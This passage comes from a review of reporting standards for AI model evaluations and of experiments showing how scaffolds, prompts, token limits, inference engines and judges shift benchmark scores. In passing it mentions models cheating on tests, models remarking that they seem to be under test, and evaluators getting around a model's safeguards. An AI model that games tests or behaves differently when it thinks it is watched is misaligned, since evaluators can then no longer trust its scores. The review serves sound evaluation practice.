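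Amironesei and Dunietz expect the burden of documentation to vary substantially with an organisation's size and capacity, and they want processes "calibrated accordingly". They don't name any fields that a small organisation could skip, but this hardly matters because so few fields are compulsory. Their advice on organising the work matters more. They tell organisations to appoint "documentarians" who coordinate the contributions of various experts, rather than leave documentation to one person. That makes sense in a company with separate teams for data, training and evaluation, but in a two-person group the documentarian is also the programmer and probably the statistician.

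They think documentation can slow a release by adding steps or speed it up by making information easier to find, but they give no figures for either effect. The draft's foreword adds that many stakeholders, "most notably from industry", expect a standard to reduce the time, effort and expertise that documentation takes. This is some evidence that companies would welcome a common format, but companies that already document their models stand to save more than a group starting from nothing.

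NIST plans to submit the final text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. Any resulting standard would still be voluntary, and "shall" in the text marks a requirement only for those who claim to conform. However, a buyer or funder could make conformity a condition of payment or funding.

### Tests made to order

NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, concerns the design of tests more than the reporting of results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The AI system then goes through a set of "events", like an athlete in a decathlon, to produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST intends the method for many kinds of AI, from statistical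 models to agents, and organisations can apply it as needed. Comments closed on October 6.

A small evaluator can use such a method to build an assessment it can afford, but the results are harder to compare with those of other assessments. If two hospitals each design an assessment of the same medical chatbot, readers need a careful description of both to compare the scores. Customised tests therefore need fuller reports than standard ones. Someone who runs MMLU can name the benchmark and harness and refer readers elsewhere for the other details.

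NIST has continued to add guidance for other types of test. On November 24 it opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February 22. Uplift is how much an AI system improves what people can do. Measuring it usually requires human participants, and reports on those studies need facts that a test harness doesn't log, such as how the researchers recruited people and what the comparison group could use.

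### The network's guide for third-party evaluators

The public institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) wrote their July 2026 guide, *Best Practice*, specifically for third-party evaluators. It builds on the January draft of AI 800-2 and goes into more detail on some points. It is guidance, and evaluators face no penalty for ignoring it. It covers existing automated tests but not how to build new benchmarks or interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents.

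The guide has a long list of things to record, including:

- the model version, the provider that served the model and the exact version of the test code
- the prompt templates, the scoring method and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- full logs of the model's answers, and of the grading if another model did it
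- a label on each log that shows whether it belongs to debugging, tuning or the final run

The network recommends using Inspect or a similar harness, which logs much of this automatically. It wants evaluators to keep the full logs but does not tell them to publish everything in them. The details it wants reported with the results include the reasoning effort, the uncertainty and any remark by the model that it seems to be taking a test.

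A harness can't log the reasons for an evaluator's choices. Those reasons matter most in elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. The network wants evaluators to record each change to the prompt or settings, why they made it and what effect it had, including changes they later dropped. Someone who tries twenty prompts has to write twenty notes, but readers can then see that the published score came from the best of them.

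To avoid inflated scores, the guide recommends that evaluators who tune their prompts do so on different questions from those that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, though a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. If the chemistry group kept 100 of its 400 questions for the final test, the standard error for one run would rise from 2.3 to 4.5 points, unless the group wrote more questions. An evaluator who never tunes the prompt does not need to split the questions.

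Other advice in the guide also goes beyond recording:

- **Repeated trials:** evaluators should run each item several times, as far as the budget allows.
- **Human checks:** people should grade a representative sample of the answers that a language model has graded. The network gives no sample size, so the work could take an hour or a month.
- **Transcript reading:** evaluators should look through failed runs for misunderstood instructions, refusals and cheating.
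- **Comparison with published scores:** a large gap may mean that the provider is serving the model badly, and the evaluator should investigate it.

According to the glossary, pre-registration is also best practice and includes drafting the results report before work on the model starts. This takes more preparation than publishing a short plan.

The network knows that many of its readers can't do all this. It advises small trial runs to catch errors before the expensive ones, and it treats cost control as a principle of test design. But it says that which items evaluators with few resources should prioritize is an "open question", and it also leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing power still counts as good practice. A group that can follow only part of the list therefore can't tell whether it has done the most important items.

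*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA. Evaluators should first establish which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They should start with lightweight tests, go deeper only if these find something, and state the limitations in the report. This is sensible advice on choosing tests, but a group that has already run its test and has one day left for the write-up would still want to know which settings to record first.

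### Canada's guidance: disclosure in proportion to risk

ISED's short post applies to every kind of evaluator, including developers and governments. It has no legal force. The default is to be as transparent as possible, but ISED wants expectations to be "proportionate to the potential impact and risk profile" of the system under test.

Under ISED's principle, the detail of a report would depend on the risk of the system, not the size of the evaluator. Two students testing whether a powerful new model can help with cyberattacks would be expected to write a full report, while a large firm could write a shorter one about a program that sorts holiday photos. This makes sense for readers, because a mistaken result about a dangerous model does the same harm whoever publishes it. But small groups then face the highest expectations on the subjects where independent tests are most valuable.

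Some of ISED's requests are easy to meet while the work is fresh and hard to meet later. When a language model grades the answers, the evaluator should give that model's version and the prompt it received. When people grade them, the evaluator should share their instructions. ISED also asks evaluators to explain why they chose a particular measure and to describe the questions, including their languages and the dates they were written. The dates matter because correct answers can change. For example, an election can change who is prime minister of Canada, so a model that gives the current answer to an older question may be marked wrong.

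Withholding material also takes work. ISED separates three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, who may need details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator who found a way around a model's safeguards might have to write three versions of one report. Someone also has to decide what a malicious reader could infer from the public version, and a small group may lack the expertise to do so.

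An evaluator can keep much of a test set private, as ISED wants, and still publish item-level results, as NIST suggests, by listing each item's score under a number, without the question or the model's answer. Other researchers could then see which items separate strong models from weak ones, but they couldn't check whether the answer key was right.

ISED warns that rigid approaches could lead to gaming or hold back innovation, but it gives no example of a standard that did either, so the warning is a reasonable concern and not a finding. It expects evaluators to use report templates more often and links to one from NIST's AI centre, but wants templates to stay flexible.

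### STREAM

STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. It is unofficial but more specific than most of the official documents. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It is meant for the developers of advanced models, who publish a report with each new model.

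The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what ability the test measures, and how that ability could contribute to an attack.
- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there are, who wrote and checked them, and how the grading works.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities.
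- **Performance:** the scores and their uncertainty.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or what else the developer compared the model with.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded and how the results supported it.

McCaslin and colleagues supply model answers and a three-page template, so a developer with good notes could probably fill in most of it quickly. The human baseline is the main expense, because a developer that wants to compare its model with trained biologists has to find them, pay them and give them time to answer the questions.

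For independent evaluators, STREAM is mainly a tool for checking other people's reports. An auditor can go through a model report criterion by criterion and mark what is missing. An outside group could also use the template for its own results, but it may not know how the version it tested differs from the one the developer later released.

### Who may evaluate

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more force than any of these texts. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As the network points out, the chapter on safety and security requires developers to ensure that model evaluations show internal validity (the score reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat the result).

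Under the same chapter, developers commit to using independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. Exceptions include models as safe as one already assessed, and developers that searched in good time but found nobody qualified. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must protect the developer's confidential information. Small developers can ask the EU's AI Office for support, but this doesn't help small evaluators, which have to convince a large company that their security is good enough. A university lab may lose the work because its students share a server, even if it knows more about toxins than any consultancy.

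In 2026 the AI Office also proposed scoring external evaluators. Workshop participants discussed the idea in July, and a report followed in October. Scores based on the quality of published tests could help an unknown group, while scores based on certificates and past contracts would favour established firms.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is voluntary and covers individual third-party evaluations. Its conditions on access, resources and freedom of analysis protect evaluators as much as they burden them, because a small group can cite them when a developer offers only two days of access and wants to approve the findings. However, a group that insists on these conditions may lose the job to one that doesn't.

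In December 2026 Bak-Coleman, who objects to evaluators' financial ties with investors in AI, criticised AEF-1 as too lax about conflicts of interest. Stricter rules would make the label more credible but would cost some evaluators their income. A ban on donors who invest in AI could hurt METR badly, depending on who its donors are. A professor on a university salary would find it easier to comply, unless the university has research contracts with AI companies.

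The new laws in California and Illinois already set some qualifications for assessors, and other US proposals would license or certify them. Clients may ignore a certificate, but assessors could not work without a licence. How much either would affect academic evaluators depends on what counts as an assessment. A university group could keep publishing benchmark scores without a licence if the term covers only audits that a law requires, but would need one if it covers any published judgement of a model's safety.

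### The requirements by type of cost

| Text | Recording | Measurement | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, voluntary) | Test settings, item-level results, transcripts, limits on claims | More than one attempt per item, if the evaluator chooses | None among the reporting practices |
| Amironesei and Dunietz, AI 300-1 (draft, voluntary) | Identity of the model or dataset; most other fields optional | None compulsory | Optional entries on funding and governance |
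| The network's guide (voluntary) | Code version, provider, settings, full logs, a note on every change to the prompt | Repeated trials, human checks of automated grading, separate questions for tuning | None |
| ISED (voluntary) | Purpose, method, settings, limitations, reasons for choosing a measure | Human checks of automated grading, or a statement that there were none | Relationship with the developer |
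| STREAM (voluntary, for developers) | Threat, construction of the test, model version, conclusions | Human or other baseline | None |
| EU Code of Practice (binds developers who sign) | Enough detail for others to repeat the test | Evidence that the test is valid | Expertise, information security and confidentiality of external evaluators |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Openness about methods | None | Independence, access, resources and freedom of analysis |

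## Audits: what published results leave out

Many items in these schemas and guides are facts the evaluator already has, such as the model version or the temperature. Researchers have audited published results to see how often those facts are reported. Two audits used software to count the empty fields in large collections of scores. In a third, analysts marked safety reports from three large developers against STREAM. The audits are good evidence that much is missing, but they don't reliably show why.

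### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues ran their Evaluation Cards software on a collection of evaluation results. On June 4, 2026, the collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Some results came from harness logs through converters, some from programs that copy public leaderboards, and some directly from contributors.

The software checked each combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric for the minimum settings needed to re-run the test. These were the temperature and the maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits for tests of agents. Of the 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5 percent) lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent. No record of an agent test contained a plan or limits.

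Results for well-known models and benchmarks were no more complete. A setting was missing from 202 of the 213 results for GPT-5 and from 4,975 of the 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The check is lenient because it does not cover the prompt or, outside agent tests, the harness, so all three of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores could have passed it. It is also too strict, because it would count fields that were reasonably left empty as gaps. In the Berkeley version of MMLU, for example, the model writes no text, so there is no answer length to report, and the temperature cannot change which letter is most likely.

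The live website now checks only for settings that apply to the result. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78 percent of 134,652 combinations lacked at least one of these settings in November 2026. This doesn't show that evaluators had improved, because the collection had changed and so had the list of settings, with the coalition now also asking for details such as the reasoning budget and the number of attempts. A single contribution can also shift the average a lot. One family of tests, aiXamine, has 311 benchmarks, about half as many as the whole collection had in June.

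The audit also measured how complete the benchmarks' own documentation was. The median benchmark had three of 28 fields filled in, or 10.7 percent. As with GPT-5's benchmarks, the figure mostly reflects whether Auto-BenchmarkCards had drafted a card, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one.

### How often a second score exists, and whether it agrees

Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the collection, 98.2 percent had results from only one reporting party. Readers could compare results from different parties for only the other 900 or so.

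Several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark in 181 cases. In 94 of these (51.9 percent), the scores differed by more than 5 percent of the metric's range, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, for instance, ranged from 84.7 percent on LLM Stats to 98.9 percent on Artificial Analysis.

Reuel and colleagues also report that only 7.2 percent of the pairs with several reporting parties had a gap above the threshold. This figure is probably much lower because most of those pairs had no two scores on the same metric to compare.

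The 51.9 percent figure is rough. For MMLU-Pro, the paper's text gives 6 models with diverging scores, while a screenshot of the website lists 82 out of 172, so the counting rules must differ. Some of the gaps may also come from mismatched names. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9 percent for "Llama 3.2" and the organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 percent. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model, and a fuller record would have let readers check.

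### Developers and outsiders on the same tests

The collection had scores from both the model's developer and a third party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. These pairs allow a fairer comparison than the whole collection because the models and benchmarks are the same. On average, the developers' entries included 0.0 percent of the basic settings and the third parties' entries included 16.6 percent. Since there are two basic settings, 16.6 percent could mean that one entry in six included both, or that one in three included only one.

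Taken at face value, this suggests that developers need a reporting standard most. They can also meet one most easily, and their omissions are harder for others to fill in. If a university group uses a public harness, a reader can look up its default settings, but a developer's internal harness may not be public.

However, a figure of exactly zero is suspicious, because even careless developers would have stated a temperature in a few cases. Many of their scores probably reached the collection second-hand, through a website such as LLM Stats that had copied them from a model report. Batzner and colleagues' list of what the LLM Stats converter keeps includes scores, source links, prices and who reported the result, but not generation settings. A developer could therefore have published the temperature in a footnote and still have an empty field here, whereas a third party that ran a standard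 harness and used its converter would have had the field filled in automatically.

The comparison therefore partly measures how each score entered the collection. The result probably isn't entirely an artefact of that, since Dhar and colleagues also struggled to find basic details in developers' own documents when they tried out EvalCards.

The third parties also did poorly, reporting only 16.6 percent of the settings. But these organisations had tested the same models as the developers, and many may have been leaderboards or testing firms, so the figure is weak evidence about university groups.

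Developers' records matter most where nobody else has published a score. Developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5 percent on general ones, but only 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. A standard that applied only to developers at first would cover the scores readers are least able to check and place no burden on small evaluators.

### Fill rates in the Every Eval Ever collection

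Batzner and colleagues counted filled fields in the larger Every Eval Ever collection, which in May 2026 held about 230,000 runs in 31 formats. Each format is a harness or another source with its own way of storing results. For each field, they calculated how often it was filled in within each format, then averaged the 31 rates.

| Field | Average fill rate across formats |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
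| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model (inference platform) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |
| Number of parameters in the model | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

The model name has a 100 percent reporting rate because it is compulsory. The rate for the number of parameters is at the low end, and outside evaluators can't report that number if the developer keeps it secret.

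The inference platform has a 27 percent fill rate in the table, yet it is missing or "unknown" for over 98 percent of individual runs. Both figures can be true if the table's rate is an average across formats that gives each format equal weight. For example, if the platform is recorded for none of the 9,900 runs in one format and all 100 runs in another, the average for the two formats is 50 percent, but the platform is recorded for only 1 percent of runs.

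The real collection is almost as lopsided. alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, supplied 162,616 runs, or 71 percent of the total. It dominates any average over runs, but if it counts as one format, it gets only about 3 percent of the weight in an average over formats.

The average over runs better indicates how likely a score picked from the collection is to come with its settings, while the average over formats better indicates how many leaderboards and harnesses pass settings on. Neither measures the share of evaluators who record their settings. The alphaXiv runs come from papers by many research groups, some of which may have described their settings carefully in the text. This matters particularly for academic evaluators, who mostly publish in papers.

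Both figures also make reporting look worse than it is. Evaluators who run a model on their own machines name the software in a different field, so they can correctly leave the platform field empty.

### Three model reports compared with STREAM

Software that counts fields can miss details that a developer gave in prose. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) avoided this problem in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* by reading the developers' own reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. These were among the most detailed reports available, and some other companies had published too little to compare. STREAM only came out in August, so the companies couldn't have followed it.

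The analysts marked each chemical or biological benchmark as satisfying, partly satisfying or not satisfying each criterion, and wrote down their reasons. Two analysts did this independently for most benchmarks, but only one did the first pass on Gemini. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. A company that withheld a detail for security reasons still got credit if a third party vouched for it.

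All three analysts helped write STREAM, so they judged the reports by their own idea of what a good report contains. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the marks.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one benchmark because some are alternatives, such as those for human or automatic grading. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a benchmark on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another benchmark. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

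The companies left out different information. On a virology test that all three used, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Between them, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight, so each could improve its reporting by copying the others.

Some of this would take very little effort. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, although human scores on the same tests were available elsewhere. When Reed and colleagues added those scores to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This gives readers a much better idea of the risk than Gemini's improvement over its predecessor does. However, the comparison favors the model on the virology test because the experts took a harder version of it.

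OpenAI reported which version of the virology test it had used but did not warn readers that this version might be too easy to separate o3 from the older o1. Both models scored 59 percent on it, with one correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

None of the companies met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing in full how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and stating which results would have changed the conclusion. A sample question takes minutes to paste in, so labour is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least for that criterion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may worry about helping attackers, giving away commercially valuable methods or letting test questions leak into training data, or may not have thought of including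 this information. The researchers recommend publishing a single question with the sensitive parts removed. For Anthropic's private test of 33 questions about bioweapons, this would help readers see whether the model had to recall facts or plan a process.

Three reports from one spring can't show whether reporting is improving. Reed and colleagues have the impression that it is, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found a decline. It also notes that developers' reports often mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods. The developer decided what to publish in such cases, though the evaluator may have kept a complete record.

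### Why a field might be empty

Readers can't tell why a field is empty just by looking at it. The evaluator may have lacked the time to fill it in, wanted to keep the setting secret or not cared about it. The setting may not apply to that test, or it may have been lost when the result was added to the collection.

Evaluation settings can be lost when results are copied, and the loss is easy to overlook. Stanford's harness, for example, saves the temperature and maximum answer length in its run files, which the Every Eval Ever converter can read. With those files, the contributor who copied GPT-4o's scores from Stanford's published results could have filled in both settings with almost no effort.

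An audit of release-day documents would also miss what developers report later. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) includes 1,493 cases in which developers reported on their own models' social impacts. Developers published 87 percent of these at the model's release and the rest later, including the fairness results for GPT-3.5, which appeared a year and a half after the model. The later reports tended to be fuller, perhaps because developers are short of time at release, or because they return to a model only when they have something substantial to add.

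The remedy depends on why a field is empty. Better converters would recover settings lost in conversion. Making the field compulsory might get an indifferent evaluator to report the setting, but it would only add work for one who lacked the time. To find out whether a setting was lost or never published, researchers would have to trace a sample of empty fields back to the original papers and logs. If it was never published, they would have to ask the evaluators why.

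The samples are also a poor guide to small evaluators. Both collections lean towards well-known models. In Every Eval Ever, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. Reuel and colleagues say their collection over-represents benchmarks in English. Evaluation Cards takes its data on runs from Every Eval Ever, so the agreement between the two audits is not independent confirmation.

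Results that nobody submitted or copied are missing, so a university group that tests a few models with its own script may never appear. Such groups may keep worse records than a large leaderboard, or they may describe their one test thoroughly in a paper.

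## Re-run experiments: which missing details change a score

Since Hugging Face compared MMLU harnesses in 2023, researchers have run similar experiments on scaffolds, prompts, token limits, automatic judges and the software that runs the model. The results help show which fields belong in a short compulsory record, though most of the experiments varied only one or two details on a few models.

### Perplexity by tokens or by words

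Batzner and colleagues used the Every Eval Ever collection for a case study of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). Researchers often use it to see how much damage they do when they compress a model. The evaluator adds up the model's prediction error over the whole text (the loss, L), divides it by the text's length and takes the exponential. Some programs measure the length in tokens and others in words:

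token perplexity = e^(L / number of tokens)

word perplexity = e^(L / number of words)

| Model | Token perplexity | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

For each model, both figures come from the same loss on the same Wikipedia text. Comparing the original Llama-2-7B's token perplexity with a compressed version's word perplexity would show a 61 percent rise even if the compression had done no damage. The unit also changes the gap between the two models. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is 50 percent lower than OPT-6.7B's when measured by tokens, but only 28 percent lower when measured by words.

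A reader who knows the text's length in both tokens and words can convert between token perplexity and word perplexity, because word perplexity equals token perplexity raised to the power of tokens divided by words. Without the lengths, the metric's exact name is still enough to prevent a false comparison. Reporting the name takes no extra work for users of EleutherAI's harness, since the converter copies the harness's label, such as "word_perplexity".

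### Three models on fourteen benchmarks

Batzner and colleagues also ran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared their scores on each item with those Stanford had published. They matched the items by content, using the code that Every Eval Ever stores for each item, and succeeded for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

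All three failures came from Entity-Matching, a test about pairs of product listings. The old and new runs used the same input files, random seed and HELM settings, and each had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but they had no question in common. HELM draws its questions from a table, and a newer version of pandas, a data-processing library whose version few evaluators would think to report, had put the rows in a different order. If the researchers had matched the questions by number, they would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

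The largest disagreement among the matched results was for Pythia on a set of logic problems. The published answers were empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored a little higher. Pythia had produced text in the original run, but each answer began with a line break. HELM treats a line break as a signal to stop, so it removed all the text that followed. The original run had apparently used a hosted service, Together AI, while the new one used software on a local machine.

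On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, 92 to 93 percent of the item scores agreed for each model. The temperature was 1, so some answers differ by chance. If a model has a probability p of getting an item right in each run, two runs agree on that item with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.04, for example, the two runs agree 92 percent of the time, mostly because both are wrong. Batzner and colleagues think chance explains most of the disagreement, and a reader could suspect this from the temperature alone. However, the results were not fully comparable, because the published files had one answer per question and the new files had five.

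Some smaller differences, mostly for Pythia, remained unexplained and could come from numerical precision, the tokenizer or a slightly different copy of the model. Batzner and colleagues concede that when a record lacks details of how the model ran, it can show a mismatch without identifying the cause. Even for Pythia's empty answers, they had to search HELM's run files and source code to trace the hosted service.

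### Scaffolds

The details behind these mismatches are mostly minor settings, but in agent tests the evaluator also chooses a scaffold. These are the scores from Batzner and colleagues' comparison on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 points |

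The benchmark has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks and Opus 4.1 lost four. The loss of four could easily be chance, but the gain of 16 is too large for that. These results are therefore better evidence that a scaffold's benefit depends on the model than that Claude Code harms Opus 4.1.

A more careful experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a preregistered study, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, with three attempts per question. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 when runs affected by a software fault were excluded. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The simplest scaffold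 had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap.

The choice of scaffold can also change which model ranks higher. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement. Across nine benchmarks, the estimates ran from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. The two Opus models swapped places on CORE-Bench Hard even though scaffolds agreed best overall on that benchmark. The estimates are rough, and the true value for Online-Mind2Web could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

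Adding tasks does little to help. Suppose M is the variance of the models' lasting differences in ability, S is the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and the evaluator uses k scaffolds. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the ranking is:

M / (M + S/k)

Only testing more scaffolds can reduce the remaining error, because it doesn't depend on the number of tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the benchmarks. But when they ranked combinations of model and scaffold instead of models alone, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. A small group that can afford only one scaffold can therefore publish a reliable ranking if it names the scaffold and limits its claim to models run with it.

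Other comparisons found even larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with one scaffold and 34 percent with another, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. The paper acknowledges that public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so these results can't show which component matters. For a custom scaffold, a link to the code is probably more useful than a description. The effect on safety tests varies by benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports drops of up to 37.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but no significant decline on another benchmark.

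Small samples can exaggerate how much a missing detail changes a score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score varied by 27 points, or four tasks, across the scaffolds, but chance variation in a single trial was about 13 points.

### Prompts

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that changes in formatting, such as spacing, could move LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. Shifts that large were unusual in their GPT-3.5 results, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts. The median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reported a 30-point shift from changing only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt.

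Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a similar pattern when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one task, they compared a plain prompt with one that included solved examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The choice of prompt changed a model's score by a median of 7 points and a maximum of 40. They also found a mistake in another benchmark, whose template contained a placeholder that four of the ten models misread. Some returned almost nothing, and one copied the placeholder as its answer. A reader might spot such a mistake in the exact prompt, but not from a field that said only "no solved examples".

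An evaluator can save the prompt in seconds but needs extra runs to find out how much its wording affects the score. *The Wording Effect* (2026), for example, proposes reporting the worst and best accuracy over several rewordings. A compulsory record could include the saved prompt and leave the rewordings optional.

### Token limits and reasoning effort

Reasoning models write long workings before they answer, so an output limit can stop them before they finish. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,000 lowered a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 62.4 to 31.9 percent. The model hit the new limit in 93 percent of its answers. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a limit of 1,024 tokens lowered Phi-4-reasoning's score from 72.2 to 53.5 percent, while the scores of models that don't reason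 at length stayed fairly stable.

Berriche and colleagues found a more extreme case in a benchmark that allowed five tokens per answer. The service they used for GPT-5.4 does not accept a limit below 16, so every request failed, and the scoring program picked out stray letters from the error messages. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent, compared with 81.4 percent when the limit was 16.

The share of answers that hit the limit is at least as informative as the limit itself, and a script can calculate it. In one test in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), raising the limit reduced that share from 95.7 to 8.1 percent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The evaluator should also state how the score treats unfinished answers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) counts them as wrong. For GPT-5 on a binary addition task, leaving them out would have raised accuracy at some problem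 sizes, by up to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Starace switched reasoning off for every model, and Hardy and colleagues treated GPT-5 at high and minimal effort as two different models. This is too little evidence to estimate how much the setting typically changes a score, but evaluators can record it in one word.

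### Inference engines and hosted services

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines, the software that runs a model, with a reference program on five models and four benchmarks. They kept the model files, prompts and hardware the same and set the temperature to 0. In six of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the best and worst engines scored less than one point apart. Across all 20, the median gap was 3.3 points and the largest was 16.6, for a small DeepSeek model on school-level maths problems.

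Much of the largest gap came from hidden defaults. The engine Ollama penalises repeated words by default, and turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. Ollama also adds a special token to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. An evaluator could have reported the temperature correctly without knowing about either default. But if the report gives the engine's name and version, a later reader can look up the defaults. Harness and scaffold names are useful for the same reason, since readers can use them to look up many settings that nobody thought to list.

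Pape and colleagues found no engine that was best for every model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect depends strongly on the model. Even when a report names the engine, a re-run may not match exactly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing one component inside a single engine altered the text of 39 to 55 percent of answers.

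Academic papers often don't name the engine. Pape and colleagues identified 2,257 papers whose authors ran models locally and released no code, and only 36 percent of those papers named the engine.

There is less evidence for hosted services. *TOPLOC* (2025) lists several changes providers may make to a model to save money or suit their business, such as using lower numerical precision or adding their own instructions to the prompt. These are good reasons to expect different scores, but they don't show how large the differences are. Pape and colleagues did not test hosted services, though they recommend reporting the provider, the exact model identifier and the date. Pythia's empty answers are one example of the problems that can arise when the provider isn't reported.

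### Scoring rules and judges

The same answers can get very different scores depending on how they are scored. On one benchmark in Berriche and colleagues' audit, a small cybersecurity model scored 0.3 percent when its whole answer had to match the key and 80.0 percent when only the beginning had to match, though the median gap between scoring rules was 1.3 points. On another test, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The model scored 100 percent on the readable answers but 0.2 percent on all the questions.

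When a language model does the grading, the choice of judge model matters more if the answers are less clear-cut. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten judge models 600 answers to very hard exam questions, together with the correct answers. Pairs of judges differed in accuracy by 1.2 points on average, but by 12.7 points on the 47 most disputed answers. Some judges mostly erred in the tested model's favour and others mostly against it. More detailed instructions made the judges stricter, but changing their reasoning effort made almost no difference. For most items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' near-unanimous verdict as the truth, which could make the judges look more accurate than they are.

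The judge's instructions can matter more than its temperature. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured set of criteria with a one-sentence instruction lowered a judge's agreement with the reference verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 points, while changing the temperature shifted it by at most 0.6 points. The effect of the instructions differed for a second pair of models.

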